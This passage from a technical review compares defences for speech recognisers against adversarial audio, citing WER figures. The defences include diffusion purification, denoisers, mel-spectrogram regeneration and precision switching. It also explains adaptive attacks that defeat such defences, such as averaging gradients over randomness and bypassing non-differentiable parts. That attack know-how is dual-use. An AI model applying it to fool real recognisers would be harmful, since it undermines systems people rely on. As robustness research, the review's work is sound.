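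Purification works less well on whole sentences. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, put a similar purifier in front of DeepSpeech and attacked 900 recordings with Carlini and Wagner's method. On the longest recordings, DeepSpeech transcribed the attacker's exact sentence in 94% of cases without the purifier and in none with two diffusion steps. But character accuracy against the true sentence rose only from 25% to 40% on these attacked recordings, and it fell from 86% to 65% on clean ones.

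Two steps of the published noise schedule add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017, close to the 0.02 used in smoothing. The purifier may therefore stop the targeted attack mainly by adding noise, which was already known to defeat such attacks. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* describes a newer variant that adjusts the amount of noise for each recording, which might do less damage to clean speech.

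Kühne and colleagues also used the purifier to detect attacks, flagging a recording if purification changed its transcript a lot. This caught 94 to 98% of the attacks but also flagged 19 to 24% of clean recordings. If one recording in a hundred were an attack, about 96% of the flagged recordings would be clean.

Nafez and colleagues compared this purifier and an ordinary speech denoiser, CleanUNet, with their own defence. They placed each in front of an ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper-medium and used perturbations made on the public model:

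| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| CleanUNet denoiser | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

The denoiser adds few errors on clean speech but gives little protection against attacks. The purifier more than doubles the errors on clean speech, which makes it a poor choice when nearly all recordings are harmless.

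Another kind of filter keeps only a mel spectrogram and has a neural network generate new audio from it. Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, using DeepSpeech 2 fine-tuned on the regenerated speech. Under their strongest energy-limited PGD attack, a generator called MelGAN lowered the WER only from 87.9% to 84.2%. Adding noise to the spectrogram before generating the audio lowered it to 52.4%, but raised the WER on clean audio from 11.0% to 16.0%. Ordinary smoothing raised the clean WER by about as much and left the WER under attack at 70.6%.

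A second generator, WaveGAN, reached 39.2% without added noise in a separate test on fewer recordings. Mehlman and colleagues suggest this is because WaveGAN takes a random input of its own, so the attacker's gradient changes at every step. If so, part of its apparent robustness may come from disrupting this particular attack.

### Attacks that account for the defence

A random defence gives the attacker a noisy gradient. Suppose the gradient at one audio sample averages +0.1 over the defence's randomness, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. A single run gives the right sign only 60% of the time, but the average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 0.1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time. This averaging, called expectation over transformation, takes 16 times as much computation per step but removes much of the protection that came only from noisy gradients. If part of the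 defence has no useful derivative, the attacker can treat that part as leaving the audio unchanged when computing the gradient, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression.

Averaging gradients can raise the measured WER substantially. For the smoothed DeepSpeech 2 with voting, the WER at 35 dB was 29% under ordinary PGD and 34% when PGD averaged 16 gradients. For Mehlman and colleagues' noisy spectrograms, averaging only five gradients raised the WER from 52.4% to 63.3%, which removed nearly a third of the defence's apparent benefit. The Whisper paper doesn't report whether its attack on the smoothed model averaged gradients, so the true WER at 35 dB could be higher than 35.6%. Kühne and colleagues computed their attacks on DeepSpeech without the purifier, so their 0% success rate applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier.

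Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, propose a defence that needs almost no extra computation: randomly switching the recogniser between three number formats, two of which store each number in 16 bits instead of 32. The switching has little effect on clean speech. Whisper's WER stayed at 2.03%, though one encoder-decoder model's rose from 2.9% to 3.8%. A perturbation tuned to one format's rounding may fail under another. But with only three formats, an attacker can add up the losses for all of them using three times the computation, and the researchers built this attack to test their method. They combined the switching with a detector that measures the recogniser's uncertainty, and report that the attacker then needs clearly audible noise to escape detection.

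Adversarial training can also make gradients misleading without any randomness, by making the loss flat or jagged near each recording. Checking for this requires running longer attacks and gradient-free attacks on the defended model itself. Nafez and colleagues ran their 1,000-step PGD and Square Attack on the public models instead. Their white-box test used only 50 steps of momentum PGD, so 54.5 to 61.0% is a lower bound on the damage that an attacker with the weights could do. Their training also covers only small additions to the waveform, so there is no guarantee that it protects against an attack that rebuilds the speech from altered features.
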